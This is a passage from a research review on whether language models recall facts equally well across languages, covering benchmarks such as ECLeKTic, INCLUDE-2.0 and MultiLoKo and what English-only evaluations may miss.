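A model that answers a question correctly in German may have read the fact in German, or it may have read it in another language and carried it over. ECLeKTic tests for the second case with facts that a model is unlikely to have read in more than one language. Goldman and colleagues used a July 2023 copy of Wikipedia in 12 languages and sampled 100 articles per language that had no counterpart in the other 11. Each article was at least 200 characters long and had at least 100 views that year. Gemini drafted a question and answer from each article's opening sentences. Human annotators then removed questions about general knowledge, such as science, and added any context a foreign reader would need. For example, they changed a Hebrew question about the television series "Survivor" to specify the Israeli version. The benchmark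 has 384 questions, each in all 12 languages. One asks who usually dubs Brad Pitt in German films. The answer, Tobias Meister, had an article only in the German Wikipedia.

The design assumes that these articles appear repeatedly in the training data, and that text in other languages rarely mentions the same facts. The first assumption is plausible, since developers often include Wikipedia more than once. The second is weaker, because a fact can appear on an English website without having an English Wikipedia article. A correct English answer may then not involve any transfer, so the benchmark probably somewhat overstates how well models transfer knowledge between languages.

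The obscurity of the topics doesn't seem to drive the results. Goldman and colleagues built a second set of 964 questions from heavily viewed articles that were missing from at least one of the 12 Wikipedias. Gemini 2.0 Pro carried over 67.8% of its correct answers on that set, compared with 65.0% on the main set.

### Scores on ECLeKTic

The benchmark has two scores:

overall success = B / N

transfer score = B / S

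N is the number of pairs of a question and a query language. S is the number of pairs where the model answers correctly in the question's source language, and B is the number where it also answers correctly in the query language. If a model gets 60 of 100 pairs right in the source language and 45 right in both languages, its overall success is 45% and its transfer score is 75%.

In early 2025, Gemini 2.0 Pro had the highest overall success of the eight models in the original paper, at 41.6%. Goldman and colleagues soon reported 52.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, with a transfer score of 77.0%. *Are Multilingual Models Improving?* (Bajpai, Briakou and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 model configurations. The table shows four of them, all older than GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2.

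| Model | Correct in source language | Correct in other languages | Gap in points | Transfer score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 68.5% | 60.5% | 8.0 | 78.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.8% | 44.1% | 8.7 | 70.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.5% | 45.2% | 10.3 | 67.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 27.8% | 25.4% | 2.4 | 61.0% |

GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, has both the smallest cross-lingual gap and the lowest transfer score. This can happen because the transfer score also depends on how reliably a model answers in the source language. A model that gets each question right half the time, whatever the language, has no gap, but its transfer score is only 50% because half of its attempts in the second language fail by chance.

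Bajpai and colleagues ask each question ten times and estimate what share of a model's source-language success rate remains in other languages. GPT-OSS-120B keeps 82.2%, almost as much as Gemini 3 Flash at 84.6%, while Claude Opus 4.7 keeps 73.5%.

When a model recalls a fact in its source language but not in another language, missing knowledge can't explain the failure. But Gemini 3 Flash also misses 31.5% of questions in the source language itself, and Claude Opus 4.7 misses 44.5%. ECLeKTic can't show whether the models have stored the answers to those questions.

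Transfer also varied widely between pairs of languages, which the averages don't show. Gemini 2.0 Pro's transfer score was 100% from German to Indonesian and 23.5% from Portuguese to Japanese, and pairs that share a script generally scored higher. Scores also depended on direction, with facts from Hindi articles carrying over to other languages 78.6% of the time on average, compared with 59.6% for facts carrying over from other languages into Hindi. English-only tests depend on transfer into English, which may be easier than transfer out of it.

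### Recalling a fact and using it

A model might fail on these questions because it can't recall the fact, or because it can't use a fact from one language to answer in another. To separate the two, Goldman and colleagues gave Gemini 2.0 Flash more help than just the name of the source language. Adding the title of the Wikipedia article raised its overall success rate from 41.4% to 47.4%. Providing the article's text in the source language raised it to 94.3%. The model could therefore almost always read a fact in one language and answer in another, which suggests that recall was the main obstacle.

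Ki, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Where's Waldo?*, found much the same with more recent models. They chose facts dated after each model's training data ended, and kept only questions that the model got wrong without help. They then gave it an English Wikipedia article that didn't contain the fact and an article on the same topic in French, Chinese, Japanese, Korean or Bengali that did. Five commercial models, including GPT-5.5, did about equally well whether the question was in English or in the other language. Three small open models did 12 to 18 points worse in English, so some models still have trouble using a fact across languages.

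The result changed when Ki and colleagues edited the English article to contradict the other one. Models then tended to give the answer from the article in the query language. The language of a question can therefore affect which answer a model gives even when the prompt contains both, just as it affected the Mandarin-English bilinguals' answers when a question had two right answers.

### Facts that models store but cannot recall

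Models may also have stored some of the facts they get wrong even when asked in the source language. Calderon and colleagues looked for such cases by testing 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia.

The strongest models, including Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5, had encoded 95% to 98% of the facts. They failed to recall 26% to 34% of the facts when answering directly, and 11% to 12% when they could reason first. A model counts as not knowing a fact if it fails even one of four questions about it, so these figures differ from ordinary error rates.

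Larger models store more facts, but that alone doesn't make the facts easier to recall. Among Google's Gemma 3 models, the share of facts that the model hadn't encoded fell from 85% at 1 billion parameters to 23% at 27 billion. As the models grew, more of their errors, as a share of the total, came from facts that they had encoded but couldn't recall.

The difference between storage and recall is clearest for rare facts. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 99.5% of the facts from the most viewed pages and 94.5% of those from the least viewed. It could directly recall 84.6% of the encoded facts from the most viewed pages, but only 63.3% of those from the least viewed.

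Calderon and colleagues varied the form of the question but not its language. Rewording the question had no significant effect in any of 104 comparisons, but reversing its direction did. GPT-5, for instance, recalled 82.9% of the facts it had encoded when the question followed the order of the original text and 74% when the question reversed that order. Reversed questions were no harder in multiple-choice form, so the models seem to have stored the link in both directions.

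A change of language could resemble either kind of change, because it keeps the direction of the question, as a new wording does, but replaces nearly all the words that appeared near the fact in training. The effect of reasoning suggests that language gaps are at least partly recall failures. Calderon and colleagues found that reasoning helped most where recall was weakest, raising Gemini 3 Pro's recall by 20.1 points for rare facts and 11.3 for popular ones. Bajpai and colleagues found the same pattern for Gemini 2.5 Flash on ECLeKTic, where reasoning raised accuracy from 42.7% to 50.9% in the source language and from 29.4% to 44.5% in other languages. About 95% of the reasoning was in English, whether or not the question was in its source language.

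### Removing facts from the training text

Benchmark designers usually have to infer what a model was trained on. In *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026) controlled the training data. They took a small model trained on English text and code and continued its training on about 60 billion tokens (pieces of words) of Persian text, mixing in some of the earlier material so that the model would not lose its English.

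Oji and colleagues chose 500 facts, such as that Albert Einstein died in Princeton, and prepared several versions of the Persian training text. They removed every sentence that mentioned the subject of any of these facts from the strictest version, so a model trained on it can't learn where Einstein died from the Persian text. If the model still prefers the correct Persian sentence, it has either carried the fact over from English or relied on a superficial clue, such as a German name suggesting a German city. To weaken such clues, they had the model choose between the correct answer and four similar wrong ones. For an Iranian's birthplace, the wrong options were other large Iranian cities.

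| Persian training text | Correct in Persian |
|---|---|
| None | 26.0% |
| Complete | 46.6% |
| Random sentences removed | 47.2% |
| Sentences with both the subject and the answer removed | 40.0% |
| All sentences with the subject removed | 32.4% |

Training on the complete Persian text raised accuracy by 20.6 points over the model without any Persian training, while training on the strictest version raised it by only 6.4. About 70% of the gain therefore came from training on Persian text about the subjects, which leaves at most about 30% for transfer from English.

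This experiment can identify a cause, which a benchmark can't. When a model fails on an ECLeKTic question in German, it may be because of the language or because the fact is harder to recall in any language. When it succeeds, it may have read the fact in German during training. Oji and colleagues compared the same facts in models that differed only in their Persian training text. Removing a similar amount of text at random made almost no difference, so the drop came from losing the facts rather than from having less text.

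The experiment also casts doubt on ECLeKTic's assumption that a model is unlikely to have learned a fact in a language that has no Wikipedia article about it. Accuracy stayed at 40.0% when Oji and colleagues removed only the sentences that contained both the subject and the answer. They suspect that the model pieced the facts together from neighbouring sentences. If so, a model may learn a fact in a language even when no single sentence states it.

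The model chose the right answer in English for about half of the facts, and it got 39.9% of those right in Persian too. This rate depended heavily on how often the English text mentioned the subject. It was close to the baseline for subjects with fewer than 1,000 mentions. Even for subjects with between one and ten million mentions, it was only 51%, compared with 82% for the model trained on the complete Persian text.

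The model had therefore stored many facts that it couldn't produce in Persian, possibly because it had never seen the subjects' Persian names. Oji and colleagues tested this explanation by restoring the names in neutral sentences that didn't reveal the facts, but accuracy fell further, to 28.0%. The repetitive sentences may have taught the model to treat the names as meaningless, so the test doesn't rule out that explanation.

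The results may not carry over to leading models. The model had only 572 million parameters, and it learned English and Persian, which use different scripts, mostly one after the other. The experiment also measured transfer out of English, whereas English-only tests depend on transfer into English.

### Noise as an explanation

In 2024, Lynn Chua and colleagues published an early test of whether models can connect knowledge across languages. They translated the answer options in MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, into randomly chosen languages. For example, a question about the capital of France might offer Paris in English, Rome in Korean and Madrid in Japanese. Models did worse on the mixed versions, which Chua and colleagues attributed to a knowledge barrier between languages. But MMLU mostly covers knowledge that exists in many languages. The mixed-language questions also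 resemble almost nothing in ordinary text, so the strange format could explain part of the drop.

Piratla and colleagues put their alternative explanation, that models are mostly just less certain outside the source language, in formal terms. They describe a model's possible answers by a list of scores, z, and a number, α, for how strongly the model favours the higher scores. A standard function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

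- in the source language, the probabilities are softmax(α₁z);
- with an unbiased error, they become softmax(α₂z) in the query language, where α₂ is smaller than α₁;
- with a biased error, they become softmax(α₂z′), where z′ has a different top answer.

Suppose three possible dates have scores of 3, 1 and 1. If α is 1, the model gives the first date 79% of the time. If α falls to 0.3, it gives that date only 48% of the time, but that is still its most common answer, so asking repeatedly would reveal it. With a biased error, the answers to repeated questions converge on a wrong date.

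Piratla and colleagues tested this by collecting ten answers to each question in each language. They converted the answers into numerical representations of their meaning and compared the average in the source language with the average in the others. The averages moved closer together as the number of answers grew. For about 90% of ECLeKTic questions, they estimated that the final distance was no larger than they would expect between correct answers in different languages. The estimate for Chua and colleagues' mixed-language questions was about 95%.

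They also found that when a language model was very consistent in the source language, its most common answer was usually the same in other languages. This fits their model, in which an answer that is far ahead in the source language stays ahead even when the language model is less certain.

Piratla and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Flash when the organisation Kreeda Bharti was established, a question based on a Hindi article. The correct answer is 1992. The model's answers averaged 1991.7 and typically varied by about eight years, but with randomness turned off, it always answered 1986. A single run without randomness can therefore miss something that many varied answers reveal. However, an average near 1992 doesn't mean that 1992 was the most common answer, and a user who wants to know the year needs the most common answer to be correct.

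### How much of the gap noise leaves unexplained

The 90% figure is a share of questions, not of the gap. It includes questions that a model answers correctly in every language and questions that it gets wrong in the same way in every language, neither of which contribute to the gap. In the extreme case where Gemini 2.5 Flash got the other 10% right only in the source language, those questions could account for almost all of its 10.9-point gap. Piratla and colleagues checked a few of these questions and found translation errors, which suggests that some of the apparent bias comes from the benchmark.

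A better estimate comes from their attempts to close the gap. They showed models each question together with translations into up to five other languages, leaving out any language that shared a script with the source. This raised the share of questions that DeepSeek-R1 answered correctly in both the source and query languages from 23.7% to 35.7%, a gain of 12 points. The other four models gained between 3.5 and 5.1 points. Comparing accuracy in the source language with accuracy in the other languages shows how much of each gap remained:

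| Model | Gap before, in points | Gap with five translations | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10.9 | 3.1 | 28% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.8 | 3.2 | 36% |
| GPT-5 mini | 3.8 | −1.7 | none |
| GPT-5 | 6.0 | 3.4 | 57% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 13.4 | 8.5 | 63% |

These shares are imprecise. The standard deviation of the source-language scores is about 2.5 points, so a remaining gap of 3 points could be due to chance. Only DeepSeek-R1 clearly has a gap left. Gemini 2.5 Flash's gap shrank partly because its source-language accuracy fell by 2.3 points.

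The gains don't show that noise was the cause, either, because adding translations could also improve access to stored knowledge, like the changes of reasoning language that Diskind and colleagues tried. Each translation gives the model another spelling of each name and more words that might prompt the right memory. For DeepSeek-R1, translating the question into English before answering worked about as well as adding five translations, which suggests that some of its errors came from weak comprehension of the other languages.

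The results most relevant to English-only testing are Piratla and colleagues' figures for questions asked in English or Chinese about facts from articles in two less common languages, Hebrew and Indonesian. Adding five translations raised the share of questions that Gemini 2.5 Flash got right in both languages from 28.7% to 34.7%, but GPT-5's share fell from 38.5% to 36.6%. When both languages were less common, GPT-5's share fell from 46.6% to 31.0%. These figures are rough because ECLeKTic has only 60 questions from Hebrew and Indonesian articles, but they give little reason to think that translations reliably recover such facts.

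### Where recall fails inside a model

Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Paths Not Taken*, looked for the point at which recall breaks down. They studied Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model from Meta, using 2,862 facts in six languages. A model of this kind processes text in a series of layers, and a technique called the logit lens shows which word it would produce if it stopped at a given layer. When the model correctly completes a Japanese sentence about the main religion of Thailand, the process appears to run as follows:

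1. The early layers convert the Japanese words into a representation that is close to English.
2. The model gathers information about the subject, Thailand. This step, called subject enrichment, is largely independent of the query language.
3. The idea of "religion" moves to the end of the sentence, where the model will produce its answer.
4. The model extracts the answer, which first appears in English, as "Buddhism", by about layer 21.
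5. The last layers convert the answer into Japanese.

The later steps depend much more on language. At layer 16, the word for the relation, such as "religion", was the top prediction for 43.3% of English prompts and 32.7% of prompts in other languages. The model also extracted the correct answer much less often when the prompt wasn't in English. Overall, it gave the right answer 21.3% of the time. In about a fifth of the errors, the correct English answer appeared in the middle layers but the model failed to convert it. In the rest, the correct English answer never became the top prediction.

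A lack of vocabulary does not fully explain the conversion errors. When Lu and colleagues gave the model the English answer and asked for a translation, it was right 56.1% of the time. They then measured the average difference in the model's internal activity between translating a word and recalling a fact. Adding this difference at layer 21 raised the conversion success rate from 39.6% to 67.7%. A second adjustment, based on the model's activity when given worked examples, strengthened the earlier steps. Together the two adjustments raised accuracy by an average of 19 points, and by 37.6 points in the weakest language.

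This is good evidence that the model had stored many of the missing facts. Lu and colleagues used the same adjustments for every language and every kind of question, so the adjustments are very unlikely to have contained the individual answers. Some of the gain may still come from better guessing, since a model that is only limited to the right type of answer, such as a religion, has few options to choose from.

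Their facts were mostly ones that English text covers well. A route through English may work less well for a fact that the model read only in Indonesian. The model must also recognise the subject before it can gather information about it, and it often seems to fail to recognise names. Piratla and colleagues took translated ECLeKTic questions and restored only the names to their source-language form. This closed 60% to 70% of the gap for Gemini 2.0 models.

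An unfamiliar spelling doesn't always prevent recall. Another question from a Hindi article is which part of a goddess's body fell at Pavagadh. Models answer it correctly in almost every language, although Piratla and colleagues found the name on the web only in Hindi, English and Korean. Still, the importance of names would help explain why knowledge transfers more easily between languages that share a script. A name like Sarwadharma can keep its spelling in Indonesian, German and English, but must be respelled in Japanese or Hindi.

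## Whether another language can get more out of a model than English

Much of the evidence so far concerns what a model loses when a question is in a different language from the original fact. Most of these losses don't affect an evaluator who tests in English, because they already have the model's higher score. An English-only test understates what the model can do only if another language brings out answers that English doesn't.

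A higher average score in another language is one sign that it can get more out of a model than English, but a language with a lower average can also elicit correct answers that the model doesn't give in English. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly in English and 50 in Greek, and 10 of those 50 are questions it got wrong in English. Luck aside, the two tests together show that the model can answer 70 of the questions, 10 more than in English alone. Most studies report only averages, so they can overlook cases like this.

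### Separating access from proficiency

In *The Masked Advantage*, Zhang and colleagues tested 79 models in English and 13 other languages, including Chinese, French, Nepali and Telugu. They used 2,058 culture-agnostic questions from Global-MMLU, which require no local knowledge, and 6,093 culture-specific questions from local exams and similar sources. Native speakers confirmed that each culture-specific question depended on local matters such as history, law, festivals or food. The number of culture-specific questions per language ranged from 73 for Japanese to 1,000 for Chinese, Hindi and Korean.

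Claude Sonnet 4 translated the culture-specific questions into English, and native speakers threw out every translation they rated less than good. Both versions of each question named the country, so asking in Greek gave the model no extra hint that the question was about Greece.

The two sets of questions may differ in difficulty, so their raw scores aren't directly comparable. Zhang and colleagues instead used an item-response model, a tool from educational testing that estimates how difficult each question is and how able each test-taker is:

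P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

Here θ is the model's ability and b is the difficulty of the question. When the two are equal, the model has a 50% chance of answering correctly. Zhang and colleagues assume that a question is equally difficult in both languages, so any difference in performance shows up in θ. For each local language, a model has four values of θ, one for each combination of question type and query language. Three gaps follow from them:

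- GlobalGap = θ(culture-agnostic, local language) − θ(culture-agnostic, English)
- LocalGap = θ(culture-specific, local language) − θ(culture-specific, English)
- KnowledgeGap = LocalGap − GlobalGap

GlobalGap measures the proficiency effect, since a local language should give no better access to knowledge that isn't local. LocalGap combines the proficiency and access effects. KnowledgeGap, the difference between LocalGap and GlobalGap, isolates the access effect. An evaluator who tests only in English should care mainly about LocalGap, because a positive value means the model does better on local questions in the local language.

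In the main results, every model did better in English than in any other language tested on culture-agnostic questions, with an average GlobalGap of −0.79. Even Chinese and French, which have a lot of training text, averaged −0.44 and −0.37. Results were mixed on culture-specific questions, where LocalGap averaged +0.48 for Chinese and +0.42 for French but was negative or close to zero for most other languages. KnowledgeGap was positive for 98% of model-language pairs.

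The mixed results make more sense when the languages are grouped by how much text and data exist in them, from least to most:

| Languages | GlobalGap (proficiency) | LocalGap (net) | KnowledgeGap (access) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telugu, Nepali | −1.22 | −0.27 | +0.95 |
| Bengali, Greek | −0.95 | −0.26 | +0.70 |
| Hindi, Persian, Korean, Polish, Dutch | −0.76 | −0.07 | +0.68 |
| Arabic, Japanese, Chinese, French | −0.54 | +0.22 | +0.77 |

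The proficiency penalty shrinks as the amount of text grows, while the access effect shows no clear trend. Local languages therefore outperform English mainly when models are already proficient in them.

The gaps also vary with a model's country of origin. Chinese models had an average LocalGap of +1.07 in Chinese, compared with +0.28 for all other models, and their KnowledgeGap was about twice as large. The two models from the United Arab Emirates showed a similar advantage in Arabic. An English-only test is therefore more likely to underestimate what a Chinese model knows about China than what an American model knows about it.

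Further training to adapt a model to a language can make a hidden advantage visible. Five models that developers had adapted this way to Greek, Polish, Persian or Arabic all had a positive LocalGap in their language, whereas general-purpose models averaged around zero or below. KnowledgeGap rose for the Greek and Polish models but fell slightly for the Persian and Arabic ones. The Persian and Arabic models seem to have done better in the local language because their command of it improved, without any gain in access to local knowledge.

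### What the gaps mean for a test score

A gap in ability adds to the log-odds of a correct answer, ln(P / (1 − P)). If a model answers half the questions correctly in English, its log-odds are zero, and its expected score in the local language is 1 / (1 + e^−LocalGap).

The Chinese average of +0.48 raises the score from 50% in English to about 62% in Chinese, so an English-only test would miss 12 points. The average for Telugu and Nepali, −0.27, lowers the score to about 43%, so the English test gives the higher score. The access effect in those two languages is +0.95, which alone would raise the score to 72%, but the proficiency penalty of −1.22 outweighs it.

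The same gap adds fewer percentage points when the English score is already high. A LocalGap of +0.48 raises a model's score from 90% to about 94%.

The direction of the access effect is more certain than its size. The culture-agnostic questions were translated out of English and the culture-specific ones into it. If translation makes questions slightly harder, it lowers local-language scores on the culture-agnostic questions and English scores on the culture-specific ones, and both inflate KnowledgeGap. Models may also have seen some of the exam questions during training, probably in their original language, which would inflate it further. The subtraction also assumes that weak proficiency lowers a model's score as much on a question about a festival as on a science problem. If the science problem requires more careful reading, GlobalGap overstates the penalty on culture-specific questions.

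LocalGap doesn't depend on that assumption, but it still compares an original question with a translation. Native speakers rated 0% to 7% of the English translations as poor and removed them, so the remaining translation errors are probably small.

### Which facts commercial models recall better in the local language

Leading models show the local advantage without any correction. Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered culture-specific questions better in the local language than in English in most cases. These models have some of the smallest proficiency penalties in the study, so the penalties do little to mask the access effect.

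INCLUDE-2.0, a benchmark of more than 220,000 exam questions in 91 languages, helps show which facts are responsible. Romanou and colleagues had GPT-5.5 translate every question into English and sort the questions by type. Some questions, such as those about mathematics or physics, have the same answer everywhere. Some are about regional topics that are well documented in English, such as major historical events. Others are about topics recorded mainly in local sources, such as folk practices or traditional instruments. The table shows how many points higher each model scored in the original language than in English.

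| Model | Same answer everywhere | Regional, well documented | Regional, mainly local sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | +5.6 | +4.7 | +11.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | +2.7 | +3.6 | +9.1 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | −1.1 | −1.0 | +6.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +1.0 | +1.1 | +6.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | −10.1 | −7.6 | −0.3 |

Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 5.6 points higher in the original language even on questions where local knowledge shouldn't matter. It is unlikely to be better at Swahili or Bengali than at English, so some of the gap probably comes from flaws in the translations or from the original questions appearing in its training data. Subtracting the first column removes most of this distortion. For the four commercial models, the remaining access effect is 5 to 8 points on facts that come mainly from local sources.

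For well-documented regional facts, the same subtraction gives a difference of less than one point in either direction. The difference therefore seems to depend on the language in which people have written about a fact, not on whether the fact concerns a foreign country. An English-only test should miss little of what a model can recall about the French Revolution, but more of what it can recall about a dance from one French village.

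Llama 3.1 70B, an older open model, shows what Zhang and colleagues call a masked advantage. On questions with the same answer everywhere, it scored 10 points lower in the original languages than in English. On facts from local sources, it scored about the same in both, because better access to those facts in the original languages made up for nearly all of its weaker proficiency.

Translation could still explain part of the remaining effect. A translator is more likely to mistranslate the name of a village dance than a term from physics, and these errors would lower English scores most on the questions where the access effect appears largest.

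### Letting the model choose its reasoning language

An evaluator can also leave the question in English and change only the language in which the model reasons. Diskind and colleagues compared several ways of doing this on two benchmarks, ECLeKTic and CLIKE. Each fact in ECLeKTic comes from one language's Wikipedia, while CLIKE covers general facts that appear in every Wikipedia tested. In the most successful single-response method, the model considers which language is most likely to have information about the fact, reasons in that language, and translates its answer back into English.

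One question, asked in Italian, was where the Argentine lawyer Rubén Saúl Stiglitz studied law. When the model went through English, it named the University of Buenos Aires, a plausible guess. When it chose its own language, it inferred from the name that Spanish sources were the most promising, reasoned in Spanish and correctly named the National University of La Plata.

| Method | CLIKE, all languages | CLIKE, asked in English | ECLeKTic, all languages | ECLeKTic, asked in English |
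|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 54.6% | 66.5% | 38.4% | 44.5% |
| Reasoning in the query language | 62.1% | 72.6% | 44.6% | 49.2% |
| Going through English | 66.2% | 66.5% | 47.6% | 44.5% |
| Choosing a language by the fact's origin | 70.4% | 75.5% | 53.1% | 56.2% |

Averaged over all query languages, choosing the language by origin gained about 16 points over a direct answer on CLIKE and 15 on ECLeKTic. Reasoning in the query language gained about 7 and 6, and going through English gained 12 and 9.

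Extra computation does not explain the difference. When the model chose its reasoning language, it used about as many tokens per response as when it reasoned in the query language. Diskind and colleagues also plotted accuracy against total tokens, and at every token budget, exploring other languages gave higher accuracy than using more tokens in the query language. On CLIKE, a single response with a chosen language was right 70.4% of the time, compared with 61.2% for a majority vote over 13 responses in the query language.

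Thinking about a fact's origin may help a model remember it, whatever language it then uses, so the gain over English may not come entirely from the language. When Diskind and colleagues told the model to reason in the source language, it scored 51.0% on ECLeKTic, 3.4 points above going through English. Having the model choose the language by the fact's origin added another 2.1 points. So most of the advantage over English remained when the model didn't have to work out the origin for itself.

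The headline gains overstate what an English-only test would miss, because they include questions in Hindi, Japanese and other languages where the model scores lower to begin with. For an evaluator who already asks in English and lets the model reason in English, choosing the language by origin adds 2.9 points on CLIKE and 7.0 on ECLeKTic. Neither gain is precise, because the standard errors of the individual scores are about 1 point on CLIKE and 2.5 on ECLeKTic. On ECLeKTic, combining 13 English responses in a final step that weighs all of them reached 53.9%, only 2.3 points below a single response with a chosen language, but it takes far more compute.

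Counting a question as correct if any attempt succeeds gives a better estimate of H, the capability hidden by language. By this measure, the model answered 75.0% of ECLeKTic questions asked in English correctly when it reasoned 13 times in English, 78.6% when it reasoned once in each of a fixed set of languages, and 83.9% when it reasoned 13 times and chose the language by the fact's origin. H is therefore about 4 points if the evaluator tries every language and 9 if the model chooses. Trying every language uses most of the attempts on languages unrelated to the fact.

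The model also has to choose a language before it settles on an answer. When Diskind and colleagues had it work through several languages within one response, in 99% of cases its answer stayed the same after it switched languages, apparently because it just translated the answer it had already written.

Diskind and colleagues used models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast, and switched off Gemini 2.5 Flash's built-in reasoning to analyse the model's output. Models that reason at length by default may already recover some of these answers when asked in English.

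Diskind and colleagues describe a similar finding from a 2025 study of "language-specific knowledge" by Ishika Agarwal and others. Agarwal and colleagues found that models answer some questions, especially those about culture, better when they reason in a language other than English. They proposed picking an expert language for each question.

Kang and Kim (2025) tested a simpler instruction in *LLMs Are Globally Multilingual Yet Locally Monolingual*. They gave four models English translations of factual exam questions from China, Korea and the Arab world, and told them to think in the original language and answer in English. Accuracy rose in all 12 combinations of model and language, but only by 0.1 to 3.2 points. Asking the question in the original language often made a much larger difference. Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite scored 71.7% on the Chinese questions in Chinese and 61.2% in English, and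 telling it to think in Chinese raised the English score only to 64.4%. The rest of the gap may come from the loss of the original wording and names, which the instruction doesn't restore, or from errors by Google's translation service.

### Different right answers in different languages

*MultiLoKo* avoids some of the problems with machine translation. Native speakers wrote 500 questions in each of 31 languages about popular local topics on Wikipedia, and human translators put them into English. Hupkes and Bogoychev call the local-language score minus the English score the mother tongue effect. Averaged over languages, it was +6.4 points for Llama 3.1 405B, +6.1 for Gemini 2.0 Flash and +3.1 for GPT-4o. It was negative for the two versions of Mixtral 8x22B, a weaker model.

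The scoring required an exact match with a reference answer, which probably inflated some of these figures, because chat models often didn't answer in the required format, especially in English. Hupkes and Bogoychev excluded Claude 3.5 Sonnet from the comparison because this problem made its English score so low. But formatting probably does not explain the whole effect, because the base version of Llama 3.1 405B followed the format well and still had a larger mother tongue effect than the chat version.

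MultiLoKo also shows that the difference in average scores can understate what an English-only test misses. Of the questions that Gemini 2.0 Flash answered correctly in English or the local language, it answered only 46% correctly in both. Together with its average scores, this implies that out of every 100 questions, it got roughly 15 right only in the local language and 8 or 9 right only in English. The averages differ by about 6 points, but an English-only test would miss around 15 correct answers. Because the model answered each question only once per language, the results don't show how many of those 15 it would have got right in English on another try.

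### When translation into English wins

Developers and researchers have often improved a model's results by translating questions into English first. Whether this works depends largely on the type of question. In *Evaluating Large Language Model with Knowledge Oriented Language Specific Simple Question Answering*, Jiang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) built KoLasSimpleQA, a benchmark in nine languages, including Arabic, Thai and Hungarian. Its general questions, such as which continent the Nile flows through, came from the Wikipedia articles that exist in the most languages. Its language-specific questions, such as one about a Cantonese opera singer's teacher, came from articles that exist in only one language. Translating the general questions into English helped most models, but models usually did better on the language-specific questions in the original language.

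A model that is weak in the local language can score higher in English, even on questions about local culture. *BERTAQA* (Etxaniz, Azkune and colleagues, 2024) tested models on 4,756 multiple-choice questions in Basque and English, about half of them on Basque culture. Every model without extra training in Basque did worse in Basque, including on the cultural questions. On the cultural questions, Llama 2 70B scored 49.2% in English and 37.4% in Basque, barely better than the 33% expected from guessing. The strongest models had much smaller gaps. Claude 3 Opus scored 71.9% in English and 71.3% in Basque.

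Etxaniz and colleagues also tested a version of Llama 2 70B with further training on Basque text. The training raised its score on questions about Basque culture, asked in English, from 49.2% to 62.6%. The model had learned about Basque culture from Basque text and could use most of that knowledge in English. It scored 64.9% in Basque, so an English-only test would have missed about 2 points. This suggests a much smaller loss than one might expect from the Persian experiment by Oji and colleagues, who measured transfer out of English in a far smaller model.

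Poor translation can easily make it look as if a model can't access its knowledge in English. The same model scored 46.3% on the English versions of the cultural questions when they were machine translated, 16 points less than with the professional translations. Anyone who had only the machine translations would have concluded that asking in Basque revealed a great deal of hidden knowledge.

In *Do You Know About My Nation?* (2025), older models such as GPT-4 did well overall on facts about China, India and Japan, but poorly when asked in Chinese and Hindi. We would expect this when English text covers a country's best-known facts and the model is less proficient in that country's languages.

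In a more recent test, models did best in English on average, even though the questions were about Nigeria. *NaijaFacts* (Afolabi, Kozodoi and colleagues, 2026) asked eight models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, 100 questions about Nigerian population and health statistics. Native speakers wrote the questions in Yorùbá, Igbo, Hausa and Nigerian Pidgin, and the team translated them into English. Any translation errors would therefore lower the English scores, whereas they usually lower the scores in other languages. The average score was still 9 points lower in Yorùbá than in English. GPT-5.6 scored 31% in Igbo and 28% in English, but a difference of three questions out of 100 could easily be chance.

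The Nigerian result fits the explanation that recall depends on the language of the sources. English is Nigeria's official language, and the country's statistical agencies publish in it. Although these facts are about Nigeria, their sources are in English, so there is no reason to expect better recall in Yorùbá.

Most of the facts also seem hard to recall in any language. No model got more than 31% of the Nigerian questions right in any of the five languages, while the three strongest models scored 66% to 79% on matching questions about the United Kingdom and the United States. Afolabi and colleagues conclude that the models never learned most of the Nigerian figures. They may be right, but a model that fails in all five languages could still have stored the fact. On small sets of English questions about the culture and politics of all 54 African countries, the best model they tested scored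 96% and 98%, so there was almost no room for another language to improve the results.

### How far the results reach

English is likely to give the best result if English text covers a fact well, if the model is weak in the local language, or if the fact is missing from the model. Another language can do better if its speakers have written most of the relevant text and the model handles the language well. Translation quality can shift the result in either direction.

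Some results look stronger than they are because the language of the question hints at the answer. *Language Models' Factuality Depends on the Language of Inquiry* (Aggarwal, Tanmay and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could name the country that various people, cities and landmarks belong to. Llama-3-70B gave wrong answers 2.4% of the time when the question was in the language of the correct country, and 9.9% of the time in other languages. But a model that doesn't recognise a Saudi artist's name can guess "Saudi Arabia" more easily from a question in Arabic than from one in English. The comparison also groups English with Swahili and Nepali, so it doesn't show how much an English-only test would miss.

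Nearly all the questions on which other languages beat English concern local or cultural facts, such as festivals, regional history and minor public figures. The main exception is CLIKE, where choosing a language by the fact's origin added 2.9 points to the score for English reasoning on general facts. INCLUDE-2.0 has some questions whose answers are the same everywhere, including ones on mathematics, physics and biochemistry. On these, two of the four commercial models scored within about a point of their English results when tested in the original languages. The other two did better in the original languages, but that advantage may come from the translations. None of these benchmarks isolates technical knowledge recorded mainly in another language, which is the case the Frontier Model Forum warns about.

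## Whether skills also depend on language, and whether newer models close the gap

Games can test skills with little influence from missing facts. If a model plays tic-tac-toe better in English than in Hebrew, missing knowledge is unlikely to be the reason, because the prompt contains the rules.

### One model playing against itself

Cheng, Gaber and colleagues (2026), in *Skill Issue*, had two copies of the same model play each other in different languages. One copy might get the rules and the state of the board in German, the other in English. There were six games:

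- tic-tac-toe;
- SimpleTak, where players try to connect two opposite sides of a board;
- Nim, where they take objects from piles;
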